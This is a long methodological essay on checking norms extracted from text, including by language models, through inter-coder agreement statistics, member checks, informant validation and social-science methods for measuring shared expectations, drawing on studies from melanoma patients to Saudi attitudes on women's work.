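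Many researchers attribute such results to a defect in kappa and also report another coefficient, Gwet's AC₁. AC₁ estimates chance agreement differently, at 9.5% for these data, and gives a value of 0.894. The choice of coefficient can change the result a great deal. *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators* (2024) ranks 23 coefficients by how high they tend to score.

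The disagreement is partly about what chance means. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* (2023) recounts the statistician Kilem Gwet's objection that kappa's chance level is calculated as if every rating were a guess. Helena Kraemer and colleagues reply that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when nearly all the cases are alike.

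The published Bangla figures imply that out of every 1,000 items, about 2 were rejected by both raters and about 96 by just one. When one rater saw a problem, the other almost never did. The high AC₁ correctly reflects that they gave the same answer on most items, but kappa is a better guide to whether they could identify the bad ones, which matters more for a filter. *BanTMedQA* does not claim high agreement beyond chance, and it keeps only the items that both raters approved.

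Kappa is undefined when both coders accept every item. In *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?*, Dey, Khanter and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and academic articles to write ten norms for each of six countries. For each country, two students born and raised there judged whether the norms were culturally representative. In some countries both students accepted every norm, so pₒ and pₑ were both 1 and the formula became zero divided by zero. Dey and colleagues reported plain agreement instead, which was at least 0.9 in every country, so each pair of students disagreed on at most one of the ten norms.

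Unanimous acceptance could mean that all the norms were good, that "culturally representative" is an easy standard to meet, or that the students were reluctant to reject a plausible sentence about their own country. Adding some norms known to be false would help distinguish these explanations, because a careful judge should reject the false ones.

If only one coder accepts everything, kappa is exactly zero no matter how carefully the other works, because observed and expected agreement both equal the other coder's acceptance rate. This happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things*. Rating scales have the same problem. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, kappa for one quality was −0.11 even though 78.6% of the ratings matched exactly and none differed by more than one point.

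### What norm datasets measured

Published agreement figures for norm datasets mostly fall in the "substantial" range, but they concern different judgments.

| Work | What the coders judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fung and colleagues | Which of two cultures a norm belongs to, with the names hidden | 0.61 (Fleiss' kappa) |
| Pujari and Goldwasser | Whether a description is relevant to the conversation | 0.74 (alpha) |
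| Pujari and Goldwasser | Whether someone in the conversation breaks the norm | 0.68 (alpha) |
| Pujari and Goldwasser | Whether a description belongs under a broader heading, such as respect for authority | 0.61 (alpha) |
| Liang and colleagues | Whether a norm is universal or specific to a culture | 0.78 (Cohen's kappa) |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two coders. None of the figures measures agreement about whether the group holds the norm. Fung and colleagues' matching task comes closest, though shared stereotypes would also raise its figure.

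The highest agreement figure was for whether a norm is specific to a culture, the judgement that needed the least local knowledge. Liang and colleagues had 100 norms labelled by two annotators with backgrounds in cross-cultural language research, who were not chosen as members of the 49 countries covered. Anyone can guess that a rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice is specific to some culture. The two annotators might also agree that an invented rule about Tongan funerals was "specific", but their agreement would not be evidence that Tongans follow it.

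### What a majority vote removes

Many projects collect several votes on each item and keep only the items a majority confirms. This works well if coders make occasional independent mistakes. For example, if three coders each wrongly accept 10% of false norms, a majority will accept only 2.8% of them.

However, a vote cannot distinguish a mistake from a real difference within the group. Suppose a third of a country's people hold a norm, perhaps because they live in one region, and three coders drawn at random from the population vote on it. At least two will confirm it only 26% of the time. A false norm that each coder has a one-in-three chance of accepting by mistake will also pass 26% of the time. The filter usually removes both, although the regional norm needed only a narrower label.

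*Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* argues that some disagreement between coders is a true property of the text. If a passage supports two readings, coders who choose differently have not made an error. The paper calls this *valid disagreement* and describes it as replicable, which suggests testing for it with a second panel. If that panel splits over the same norm in the same way, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Projects that discard the disputed items cannot run this test.

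Liang and colleagues describe the 1,022 norms that failed their two-of-three vote as ambiguous, but some may instead have had the wrong label, which the researchers could have corrected. Annotators could only agree or disagree with the proposed label, so unless some votes were missing, at least two of the three rejected the label of every discarded norm.

Filtering also makes the remaining data look more reliable. Among the norms that Liang and colleagues kept, 97.4% had unanimous votes. They point out that this figure describes the filtered list, not the difficulty of the task, and they publish the votes on those norms so that others can see the 85 that split two to one.

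### Whether to measure agreement at all

Content analysts consider a codebook a failure if it gives different results when different people use it. Hayes and Krippendorff argue that without evidence of agreement, nobody can tell whether the data reflect the material or the quirks of the person who read it. They note that respectable journals typically require such evidence.

The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke reject this requirement for reflexive thematic analysis, their widely used method for finding patterns of meaning in interviews and other texts. The researcher reads the material repeatedly, codes it, groups the codes into themes and revises them, treating their own perspective as a resource for the analysis. Braun and Clarke argue that researchers who rely on agreement figures assume a correct coding exists before anyone interprets the text. In their view, two people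 who code alike may only have learned to read the same way, and may have settled for shallow codes because those are easier to agree on.

The dispute is also about status. Schroeder and colleagues cite a worry among qualitative researchers that reviewers increasingly judge interpretive work by positivist standards, meaning objective measurement modelled on the natural sciences.

Nora McDonald, Sarita Schoenebeck and Andrea Forte offer a compromise in their 2019 guidelines, *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*. In their view, whether to use agreement figures depends on what the codes are for. The figures make sense when the codes are the end product, for instance because several people must apply them consistently or someone will count them. They make less sense when coding is a step towards finding themes, or when the interpretation depends on one researcher's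 expertise.

By that standard, a list of norms needs agreement figures for some of its claims. Readers of a transcript should agree on whether a host offers food twice. But they have to interpret what the second offer means to the guest, and two outsiders could agree because both chose the obvious reading. Neither side of the dispute gives a reason to think this agreement would make the outsiders right. Krippendorff separates replicability from accuracy, and Braun and Clarke doubt that the agreement is worth seeking.

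### A model as the second coder

Researchers increasingly use language models for coding. Schroeder and colleagues interviewed twenty researchers in 2024, and fourteen were exploring models for collecting or analysing data. Speeding up coding was among the most common uses. A model is a convenient second coder because it can apply written instructions to thousands of items without consulting another coder. Running one model twice is a weaker test than comparing two coders because it measures only what Krippendorff calls *stability*, or whether a single coder repeats the same answers.

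Liang and colleagues compared people and models directly when they checked GPT-5.5's scoring of chatbots' responses. On 200 responses, two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.78. A third person settled their disagreements, and GPT-5.5 agreed with the final labels at 0.72. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed at 0.68, but at 0.89 on a separate sample of 10,500 responses. Because the gap between the two models' results is large and unexplained, it is hard to say whether models agree more with each other than with people.

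The 0.72 agreement is reasonable evidence that GPT-5.5 could do much of these annotators' work, but not that the labels are true. The annotators' guidelines mirrored GPT-5.5's prompt, so a mistaken description of a statement's error could lead both the annotators and GPT-5.5 to the wrong label.

The same applies to the two outsiders. A model that copied one of them perfectly would have a kappa of 1 with that person and 0.73 with the other, and would still accept the 25 norms that members rejected. High agreement with a community member would be more valuable, because it would show that the model can reproduce that member's judgments, at least on norms like those tested.

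Agreement is even weaker evidence if the person sees the model's answer first. Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis*, describe a procedure in which GPT-4 proposes codes with short justifications, and researchers then merge, reword or discard them. The 25 experienced researchers who discussed this approach at a workshop thought models could support interpretation but not replace it. Reviewing suggestions may be a sensible way to work, but reviewers are not coding independently. If they accept most of the codes, it could be because the codes are good or because the reviewers deferred to fluent justifications.

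In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025) judged codes by Braun and Clarke's criteria rather than by agreement figures. Models and experienced researchers coded 15 interviews with software engineers about their well-being, and four experts compared the codes without knowing which came from models. The experts preferred the models' codes 61% of the time, but found that the models split the material too finely and missed meanings the speakers had left implicit.

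The models may have missed meanings partly because they were prompted to code for "semantic" meaning, which in thematic analysis is what a speaker says explicitly, but the scoring guide rewarded a balance of explicit and implicit meanings. The judges who preferred the models' codes were also experts in research methods, not the engineers, who might not have recognised themselves in either set.

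## What happens when an interpretation is returned to the people it describes?

Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues coded interviews with software engineers, who could have answered some questions that the four experts could not, such as whether a remark about overtime was a joke or a complaint. Asking them would have been a member check, in which a researcher returns an interpretation to the people it describes and invites them to correct it. Agreement between coders cannot expose a mistake that they all make, but a participant could notice it because he or she knows what the remark meant.

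### Where the member check came from

The education researchers Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba made the best-known case for member checks in *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985). Qualitative researchers were then struggling for recognition alongside those who ran experiments and surveys, and Lincoln and Guba proposed standards suited to interviews and fieldwork. One was *credibility*, roughly whether the people in a study would find its account of them believable. Those people are the obvious ones to judge this, and Lincoln and Guba considered the member check the most crucial technique for establishing credibility.

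Researchers also return interpretations to participants because the same person often conducts the interviews and analyses them, so one person's assumptions can shape both the questions and the reading of the answers. A widely used checklist for reporting qualitative health research now includes member checking. But Birt, Scott and colleagues note in *Member checking* (2016) that published papers seldom give the procedure and its outcome more than a sentence, which makes it hard to tell what the checks achieved.

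### From transcripts to summaries

The simplest way to return material to participants is to send them the transcripts of their own interviews. They can correct facts, add things and delete passages they regret. Some dislike seeing their speech in print, while others are glad to have their experience on record. Reviewing a transcript checks the transcription but not the analysis. A host in Lucknow could confirm that she said "please, eat something" without learning that a researcher had taken it as evidence of a rule.

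In a member check interview, the researcher meets the participant again to discuss the transcript or an analysis of it. There is time to explain, and the researcher can help if the material is upsetting. However, many people find it hard to tell a researcher face to face that the interpretation is wrong. A focus group has a similar drawback, because one person who disagrees may not want to contradict the others. Participants may also miss the session. Birt and colleagues describe a group for seven people with traumatic brain injuries, two of whom did not attend.

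Birt and colleagues developed a fourth form, the five-step synthesised member check, for a study of 63 people recently diagnosed with melanoma, a serious skin cancer. The interviews covered how these patients noticed a change in their skin and decided whether to see a doctor.

1. The researchers wrote a four-page summary of their findings from all the interviews, in plain language, with quotations and blank space for comments.
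2. Specialist nurses checked whether each person was well enough to receive it. Two people had died, seven were too ill, and the nurses were unsure of four addresses.
3. The researchers posted the summary to the other 50 people, with a letter explaining that the results were not final. They asked whether the summary matched each person's experience and whether the person wanted to change or add anything.
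4. They recorded who replied. Twenty-eight people (56%) returned the document, 16 of them with substantial comments, eight with brief ones and four with none.
5. They coded the comments in the same way as the interviews and looked for any that contradicted the findings.

Nearly everyone agreed with the summary. A patient answered "no" to the statement that people sometimes think a change in their skin is not serious enough for a doctor, and instead blamed the rushed, chaotic atmosphere at the surgery. Birt and colleagues took this as support for another finding, about how health services discourage patients, and decided no further analysis was necessary.

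The check produced new information. Eleven patients had said in their interviews that a health professional had at first reassured them, so the researchers used the summary to ask what advice would have helped them keep an eye on their moles. The check was weaker as a test of the findings. Only 16 of the original 63 people, about a quarter, wrote substantial comments, and the 22 who did not reply cannot be assumed to agree. Birt and colleagues recommend open questions, but part of their own form states a finding and then asks, "Do you agree?", which may have encouraged people to say yes.

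### What people corrected

A member check with English and Spanish speakers gave people an easier way to disagree. Researchers were evaluating housing services for 36 survivors of intimate partner violence in a large city on the US west coast, and more than half of the survivors spoke mainly Spanish. Reading full transcripts might have revived traumatic memories, so the researchers made one poem in English and one in Spanish from short first-person phrases in the interviews. They did not translate either poem for the analysis. Ten people came to a session interpreted between the two languages. They marked in green the lines that matched their experience and in pink the lines that did not, then hung their copies on the wall and compared them.

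All of them marked 85% of the lines green. The pink lines led to a more useful discussion about whether a line was completely untrue, untrue only for a certain period, or true to a different degree. The same distinctions would help with a candidate norm, because they separate an invented norm from one with the wrong scope or force. People who marked both poems also found the Spanish one "more spiritual". The researchers might have missed this difference if they had worked only in English.

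The check had two weaknesses. The researchers had invited 33 people but could not reach 14 of them, so those who came may have been on better terms with the organisation. The lines they marked were also participants' own words, without the researchers' interpretation, so a green line showed that others shared the experience but not whether they agreed with the interpretation.

Participants disagreed far more often in a study of how forced migrants in Scotland and England use public libraries. For *Community Validation as a Method to Establish Trustworthiness in Qualitative LIS Research*, Salzano, Hall and colleagues (2023) first interviewed 30 "gatekeepers", people who provide migrants with information. They then asked six forced migrants to respond to the findings, rewritten as single sentences. The migrants agreed with seven themes, adding detail to three of them, and disagreed with eight.

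Six people, recruited partly through one another, cannot establish that the gatekeepers were wrong about migrants in general. Still, the result shows that it matters who checks the themes. The gatekeepers had supplied the original interviews, so a conventional member check would have gone back to them, and they might well have approved all 15 themes. But they were describing other people, as a model does when it writes about Indian hosts.

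### How to interpret a "yes"

David Thomas reviewed published member checks in *Feedback from research participants* (2017) and found little evidence that they improve a study's findings. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), twelve participants read a 15-page report and then discussed every finding in individual interviews. The researchers asked them whether each finding reflected their experience and whether anything was inaccurate, overstated or missing. Their answers added explanation but changed none of the interpretations, which fits Thomas's conclusion.

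If a member check changes nothing, the findings may have been right, or the participants may have been unable or unwilling to say what was wrong. Defenders of member checks can reply that a test is not useless just because a good study passes it. But researchers should not describe approval as strong evidence unless the participants had a realistic chance of disapproving.

The sociologists Robert Emerson and Melvin Pollner showed their account of psychiatric emergency teams to people who worked on them, and wrote in 1988 that approval was hard to interpret. It could mean that the account was accurate, or that the reader had skimmed it, liked the researchers, or was thinking about how the account might affect the team's future. Criticism was ambiguous for the same reasons. Emerson and Pollner concluded that a member's response needs interpreting too, so it cannot by itself settle whether the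 first interpretation was right.

Politeness also makes participants' agreement a less reliable check. Birt and colleagues cite the anthropologist Sue Estroff's suggestion that patients may accept a researcher's account as they would accept a doctor's decision. Participants who defer like this know things independently of the researcher, but their answers aren't independent, so they add no more than a second model that repeats the first model's answers.

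Researchers can reduce the pressure to agree by telling people that the results are provisional and letting them answer in private. They may then get fewer replies, as Birt and colleagues did by post, although response rates vary a lot with the people and the task. In *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), a study of software engineers, 16 of 20 participants answered an online questionnaire about a summary of the findings. Fatigue is a problem in any format. Someone who has already spent an hour in an interview may agree with a 15-page report because that is the quickest way to finish.

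### When the participant and the researcher disagree

The nursing researcher Janice Morse raised another objection in 2015. If a participant rejects an interpretation, someone has to decide which version to use. Researchers who always defer to participants give up analysis, but if they never defer, they waste the participants' time. Morse also pointed out that the analysis combines many people's accounts, so a participant may not recognise the result even if it is sound. Birt and colleagues reply that people should still be able to find their experience in the final results, especially if those results are meant to change how a clinic treats patients.

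Salzano and colleagues instead report the disagreement as a finding. The eight themes that migrants contradicted showed where library policy might rest on a mistaken picture of them, and the migrants often explained why they disagreed. This works well for research that doesn't have to choose between two accounts, but it is less helpful to someone compiling a list of norms, who has to decide whether to keep each sentence.

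The weight of people's objections to a stated norm depends on the type of claim. If hosts reject an emic claim, such as one about what is polite, their rejection is strong evidence against it. If they reject an etic claim, such as one about how often they bring out food, a count can show that they are wrong, as the mortality figures did for Harris's farmers. Claims that mix the two are harder to judge. If a researcher writes that hosts insist on feeding guests to display their wealth, a host's denial is evidence about what the custom means to her, but wealth could still explain why the custom persists.

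People may also be unable to confirm norms that they follow. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) observes that many rules are largely invisible to participants, who take them as "the way things are done". A host who has never seen anyone stop offering after one refusal may not think of the second offer as a rule, and may tell a researcher that no such rule exists. This is a serious problem for interviews that ask people to list their norms, but less so for a member check, because recognising a mistake is usually easier than stating the rule. Few English speakers can explain how they pronounce *r*, but most notice when someone says "lip" for "rip". This is another reason to show people concrete scenes as well as sentences.

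### Nobody to return to

Researchers cannot run a member check on most machine-extracted norms. Fung and colleagues could not have asked Puro what he meant when he spoke to Todd, because Puro is a character in a film. The screenwriters could have explained the scene, but that would have checked only the interpretation of the scene, not the norms of Indian households. Forum posts have real authors, but a researcher who collects thousands of posts may have no practical way to contact the people who wrote them.

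Sometimes the data include the community's response. For *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), three coders inferred the unwritten norms of five health forums on Reddit from 50 posts whose comments had received very different scores. The coders worked out separately why readers might have voted a comment up or down, then agreed on a list. Votes are better evidence of a norm than the text alone because they record approval and disapproval, but they don't record the reasons. A comment can get a low score for breaking a norm or for being dull, and the coders could not have asked voters which it was because Reddit does not reveal who voted.

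When researchers report "human validation" of extracted norms, they usually mean informant validation, in which members of the group judge a norm but did not supply its source. The 212 annotators who judged the pictures in *NormViz* did this, as did the pairs of students who judged norms from their own countries for Dey, Khanter and colleagues. Returning an interpretation to the person who supplied the source answers a different question. If a host in Lucknow explains that she offered food a third time because her guest was shy, she corrects the interpretation of that one evening. She has special authority over what she meant, but not over what her neighbours expect of one another.

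Informant validation is therefore more than a substitute for a member check, because a norm is a claim about a group. Other members of the group are better able than one speaker to notice that a norm is invented or belongs to someone else, but less able to notice that the model misunderstood the conversation, particularly if they see only the extracted norm. Where the speakers are available, a project could ask them what they meant and ask other members whether the group shares the expectation.

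Another approach is to begin with the group instead of a text. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes a project called STELA, which held focus groups where underrepresented communities in the United States deliberated about norms for AI systems. Somebody still has to write up what they decided, but the participants can then correct it. Other projects use a model to fill in what people did not say. For *Chain of Alignment* (2024), a representative sample of Americans submitted more than 1,000 statements about how chatbots should behave, and the researchers used predictions for the votes that participants had not cast. Even an accurate prediction cannot replace a member check, because it gives the participant no opportunity to disagree.

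### A model that asks people to correct it

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) comes closest to a true member check on a machine's interpretation. The 500 participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three difficult requests that a chatbot might receive, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do. GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer.

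The interview was meant to get past slogans. If someone wrote "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 might respond with questions about a time when they had acted on the concern behind that statement, or about somebody they admired for doing so, and what that person paid attention to. It then used the answers to write a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to when making a choice. The participant could edit the card until satisfied with it.

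Of the participants, 97% reached a card, and 89.1% felt well represented by the process, which took a median of 15 minutes. People whose first message was strongly ideological were as likely as others to feel that the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. This is encouraging because GPT-4 was interpreting the participants' own words, and they could change the text themselves.

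However, these figures measure completion and satisfaction, not the share of first drafts that were right or the share of errors that people noticed. GPT-4 also conducted the conversation before it wrote the card, so its questions may have led people towards wording they then recognised as their own. Removing duplicates left only 85 values, so many people shared a card with others. They had approved their own cards, which is not quite the same as approving the shared versions that may have replaced them.

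GPT-4 had more influence in a later step, where it wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Participants then voted on whether those people had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to make the change seem plausible. They acknowledge that they do not know how far a convincing story can sway people, or whether the process would work in countries such as Nigeria or China.

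The main limitation for studying norms is that Klingefjord and colleagues deliberately exclude them. They define values as what a person cares about for its own sake when choosing, and they list norms, rules and slogans among the things people talk about before they reach their values. Someone who said that a host must offer food twice would be asked what good the rule protects. The finished card might then describe generosity well but leave out the second offer and what the neighbours would think of a host who forgot it.

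### Persuading people about themselves

A successor, *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), is closer to extraction because its participants were not talking about values when they supplied the material. Twenty people in their twenties chatted with an AI companion for about a month about work, friends, games and meals. They also filled in a standard values questionnaire, rating 57 statements from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). A language model used the chats to answer the same questionnaire on each person's behalf.

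The model's answers matched the participants' exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Two people choosing numbers from 1 to 6 at random would match 17% of the time and be within one point 44% of the time. Participants then saw two unlabelled charts of their values, one from their own answers and one from the model's. Fifteen thought their own chart represented them better, and five preferred the model's.

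When participants read the model's reasons, they found errors that an outside coder could easily have missed. One man had rated wealth as important to him, but the model rated it low, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. He called the connection "super forced". The model gave a woman the highest score for wanting to avoid being shamed because she had joked about being embarrassed to exist. She had given herself a 3, and explained that she did not really care what people thought. The model had recorded her words correctly but misread private embarrassment as concern for her public image.

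Another participant, by contrast, had rated the importance of living in a secure and stable country a 5, while the model had rated it a 2 because the subject never came up. After reading this explanation he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The model had treated silence as evidence that he did not hold the value, and its fluent explanation seems to have persuaded him. Yun and colleagues interpret this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment.

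The explanation may also have helped him see something true. Other participants realized from the model's reasoning that they had misunderstood survey questions, and a Korean participant thought that people from her country tend to choose answers in the middle of a scale. Someone who changes their mind after reading an explanation may be correcting a mistake or just deferring to the model, and the change alone does not show which. This is Emerson and Pollner's difficulty again, but with an interpreter that can produce a personal and plausible reason for every claim. Because the participants had answered the survey before seeing the model's version, the researchers could see that some of them changed their minds. If the researchers had only asked people to approve the model's chart, they would have recorded the agreement but missed the change.

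People can also approve an interpretation that leaves out what matters. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), one model interviews people, and another uses the transcript or a summary to predict how they will answer 25 dilemmas. The paper concludes that interviews elicit traits and not decision policies. A person might agree with every sentence of a summary that calls her generous and careful, but the summary might not show what she would do when the two conflict. Asking her about particular cases is one way to find out.

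### Better questions than "Is this correct?"

Suppose a researcher shows a woman in Lucknow the sentence that in India it is polite to always offer guests food and drink, even if they decline, and asks, "Is this correct?" Fung and colleagues asked GPT-3 almost the same question. The woman is a better source than GPT-3, but the question is no better, because the sentence makes several claims at once, about India, politeness, "always" and refusals. If she thinks it is mostly right, she will probably say yes, and the researcher will not learn which part was wrong.

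More specific questions give her something to do besides approve. The answers in the table are invented to show how each question could work.

| Question | Possible answer | Misreading it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| When would this be wrong? | "When someone is fasting, or has only come to read the meter" | Wrong scope, and wrong force if "always" is too strong |
| Who would object? | "My cousins in Mumbai, who ask once and leave it" | Wrong group |
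| What happens if someone does not do it? | "Nothing", or "My aunts would talk about it for a year" | Invented norm or wrong force |
| What is missing? | "The guest has to take a little in the end" | Omission |
| What does the guest mean by saying no? | "That they don't want to seem greedy" | Wrong meaning |

The third question comes closest to Bicchieri's definition. If nobody would expect the food or think less of a host who forgot it, the sentence probably describes a habit. But an answer of "nothing" is not conclusive, because people may follow a norm so reliably that the informant has never seen anyone break it. The last question is necessary because an informant could answer the other four sensibly while the researcher still believed that Indian hosts ignore what their guests want.

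Questions about oneself can also be embarrassing. Few people want to admit that they let a guest go hungry. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of how people use language models, the interviewer asked participants what their friends and peers did, to get candid answers about norms and secret use. Asking "What would your neighbours do?" also helps because a norm depends on what people expect of one another. Informants can be mistaken about their neighbours, as the landlords in Bicchieri's example were, so their answers are evidence of what they expect their neighbours to do, not of how many actually do it.

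The hardest question for informants to answer well is what is missing, because reading a list directs their attention to what is on it. McGaha and D'Urso used free listing as an alternative to member checking in a study of Generation Z's experiences at work. In free listing, people name everything they can think of that belongs to a topic. A researcher could ask informants to list what a good host does when someone visits before showing them the model's norms. Anything that many informants list but that is absent from the model's norms is a likely omission. Tacit norms may be missing from both lists, so informants should also see a short scene in which the host does something slightly wrong.

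Asking an informant to describe a visit in her own words before showing her the model's sentence also gives her an answer to compare with it, and the researcher can see whether she changes that answer. Good wording does not guarantee corrections, as the twelve participants who read the 15-page report show. The matches in the table follow from the definitions of the errors, not from an experiment. To test them, a researcher could give informants a list containing known errors of each kind and count how many they find with each question.

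## What if informants disagree or are mistaken?

Good questions help only if the informant knows the answers. One woman in Lucknow may say that a host should offer food again after a refusal, while her neighbour says that one offer is enough. Their families may have different norms, or one of them may have misjudged what people around her expect. Even if they agreed, both could be mistaken.

### What people misremember

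Researchers can check some of what informants tell them against records. Bernard, Killworth and colleagues (1984), in *The Problem of Informant Accuracy*, reviewed these checks and concluded that about half of what informants report is probably wrong in some way. In one experiment, deaf people in the Washington area who typed messages to one another by teletype ranked the others in their group by how often they were in touch. According to their logs, the person they contacted most was among their top four only 52% of the time. Of 736 Americans who had neither registered nor voted in the 1976 presidential election, 217 said they had voted.

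Most of these studies tested memory for events, such as illnesses and telephone calls, so the figure of one half does not carry over to norms, but the direction of the errors is more relevant. David Kronenfeld, a co-author of the review, had asked people leaving restaurants what the waiters and waitresses were wearing. The customers agreed more closely about the waiters' clothes than about the waitresses', although none of the restaurants had waiters. In another test, most people who had recently attended a talk in a room with the only blue chalkboard on campus remembered it as green. When the interviewer insisted they were mistaken, most of those who had said "green" soon gave in, while those who had said "blue" did not.

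Kronenfeld's explanation is that people who don't remember a detail describe what is usual. The informants' accounts of the waiters were false, but they may have been quite accurate about how waiters are supposed to dress. A researcher studying norms might therefore learn from an informant who is wrong about events.

However, the question about waiters implied that there had been waiters, and people accepted this. Similarly, if a researcher asks what hosts in Lucknow do when a guest refuses for the third time, an informant who has never seen this happen may still give a plausible answer. It is safer to ask first whether it happens. More interviews will not remove this kind of error, because informants who share the same assumptions will agree with one another.

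People may also state a rule that they do not apply. Between 1930 and 1932, the sociologist Richard LaPiere drove across the United States with a Chinese couple. All 184 restaurants they visited served them, and only one of 67 hotels turned them away. LaPiere later asked the same businesses by letter whether they would accept Chinese guests, and 92% answered no. The replies were poor evidence of how staff would treat a Chinese couple in person, but they may have shown what owners thought other customers expected.

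### Mead and Freeman in Samoa

The best-known dispute about informants in anthropology also concerned the difference between rules and conduct. Margaret Mead worked in American Samoa in 1925 and 1926, mainly with girls and young women. In *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928), she described an easy adolescence in which love affairs before marriage were common. Derek Freeman, who had begun fieldwork in Western Samoa in the 1940s, argued in 1983 that Mead was badly wrong and that Samoans guarded their daughters' virginity closely. He later concluded that her informants had hoaxed her. Fa'apua'a Fa'amū, a friend of Mead's from 1926, had said in old age that she and another woman jokingly told Mead that they spent their nights with boys.

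The anthropologist Paul Shankman reassessed the evidence, including unpublished interviews in which Fa'apua'a said that Mead had not asked her about adolescents' sexual conduct. Shankman concluded that the joke could not have been the basis of Mead's account, which relied on what Mead had learned about the girls she was studying. He also argued that Samoans combined a strict public morality with more relaxed private conduct, and that Mead had given the public morality too little attention and Freeman too much.

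On that view, few of the informants had to be lying. Freeman had close ties to chiefs, who would probably describe the rule, while girls knew more about how often their friends broke it. A sentence beginning "In Samoa, young women" could describe the rule correctly and still be wrong about what people did.

Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, cite the dispute as a reminder that anthropology needed more objective ways to decide which answers to believe. They propose a statistical method, cultural consensus theory. It can help when some informants know more than others, but the researcher must first decide whether to ask about conduct, opinions or expectations.

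### A norm that most people privately reject

Informants are often wrong about one another's opinions. In *pluralistic ignorance*, most people privately hold one opinion but believe that most others hold the opposite one. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, looked for it among young married men in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly made the final decision on whether their wives took a job.

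The researchers brought together 500 men in Riyadh in groups of 30. The men in each group came from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid the men for accurate guesses about how many others in their group had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low. In a national survey of about 1,500 men, 82% agreed and 92% underestimated how many others did.

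The men might have been telling the researchers what they thought a university wanted to hear. To test this, the researchers gave some participants in the national survey a list of policy positions and asked only how many they supported, so nobody had to reveal a view on any one of them. Only some of the lists included women working. The researchers estimated from the difference in average counts that 80% supported it, almost the same as the share who said so directly.

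The researchers also told half of the men in Riyadh how many in their group had really agreed. All the men then chose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Among the men who weren't told, 23% chose the service, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among those who were. Three to five months later, the men who had been told were also more likely to report that their wives had applied for a job outside the home (about 16%, compared with 6%). The study was too small to show whether more of the wives had found such a job.

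These results suggest that some of the men had been following what they thought others expected, which is the conditional preference in Bicchieri's definition of a norm. They do not show that most men thought they were in the minority, because a man who guessed 70% when the answer was 82% also counts as underestimating, although Bursztyn and colleagues describe the errors as substantial. Misperceptions may also depend on the exact question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, found similar underestimation of support for women's work, but markedly different patterns on questions about its effects on the family.

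A survey of opinions and a survey of expectations would therefore produce different norms for the same men. The opinion survey would record that they approve of women working outside the home, while the expectation survey might record that a man risks disapproval if his wife does so. An informant who warns a newcomer about that disapproval is mistaken about what his neighbours think, but he may be right about the reactions they expect from one another.

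Both sentences can go on a list if their wording makes the difference clear. "Saudi men disapprove of women working outside the home" doesn't make it clear, and would spread the misperception. Bursztyn and colleagues found that misperceptions were largest among men who rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, so even a well-connected informant may never have heard anything to correct him.

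### How to measure expectations

Bicchieri asks about each part of the definition separately. A researcher in Lucknow could use questions like these about the second offer of food.

| Question | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Should a host offer again after a guest refuses? | Personal opinion |
| Of ten households on your street, how many do? | Empirical expectation |
| Of ten women on your street, how many would say that a host should? | Normative expectation |
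| If you moved to a street where nobody did this or minded, would you still do it? | Conditional preference |

The researcher can check answers to the third question against the neighbours' own answers to the first. Bursztyn and colleagues did this in Riyadh and paid the men for accurate guesses, which gave them a reason to guess carefully. The last question is harder to check because people may not know how they would behave on another street. An experiment that changes people's expectations, as the Riyadh study did, provides better evidence.

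The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber published another method in 2013. Participants read about a situation and rate each possible action on a scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. They earn money if their rating matches the other participants' most common rating. This makes the task a coordination game, in which everyone does best by choosing the answer they think others will choose. A participant who privately finds second offers tiresome would still earn more by rating them as appropriate if others are likely to do so.

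Krupka and Weber tested the method on experiments in which one person divides money with a stranger. Participants rated the same final division as less appropriate when it resulted from taking money from the stranger than when it resulted from giving too little. These ratings helped predict how people behaved in the two versions of the experiment.

The game measures shared expectations well when participants have a shared norm to coordinate on. But it pays them for matching each other's answers, whether or not those answers are true, so they could coordinate on a stereotype or an official rule that nobody follows. The result also depends on who is playing. If most players come from one region, a player from another region earns more by reporting the majority's norm than her own.

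### Estimating the answers without an answer key

A researcher has to combine answers from informants who disagree. A simple vote treats all informants as equally knowledgeable. Romney and colleagues' method uses agreement among the answers to estimate how much each informant knows, then gives the more knowledgeable ones more weight. If informants answer separately, those who know the norms will tend to give the same answers, while those who are guessing will match the others less often.

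The method requires three assumptions.

1. *Common truth:* every question has one answer for the whole group.
2. *Local independence:* informants answer separately, so they match only because they know the same answers or happen to guess alike.
3. *Equal difficulty:* an informant has the same chance of knowing the answer to every question.

Informants need to answer independently, which rules out group interviews, even though groups may remember more. In one classroom experiment that Bernard and colleagues describe, larger groups of students retold folk tales more accurately than smaller ones. But a group gives only one set of answers, so researchers can't tell from it who knew what.

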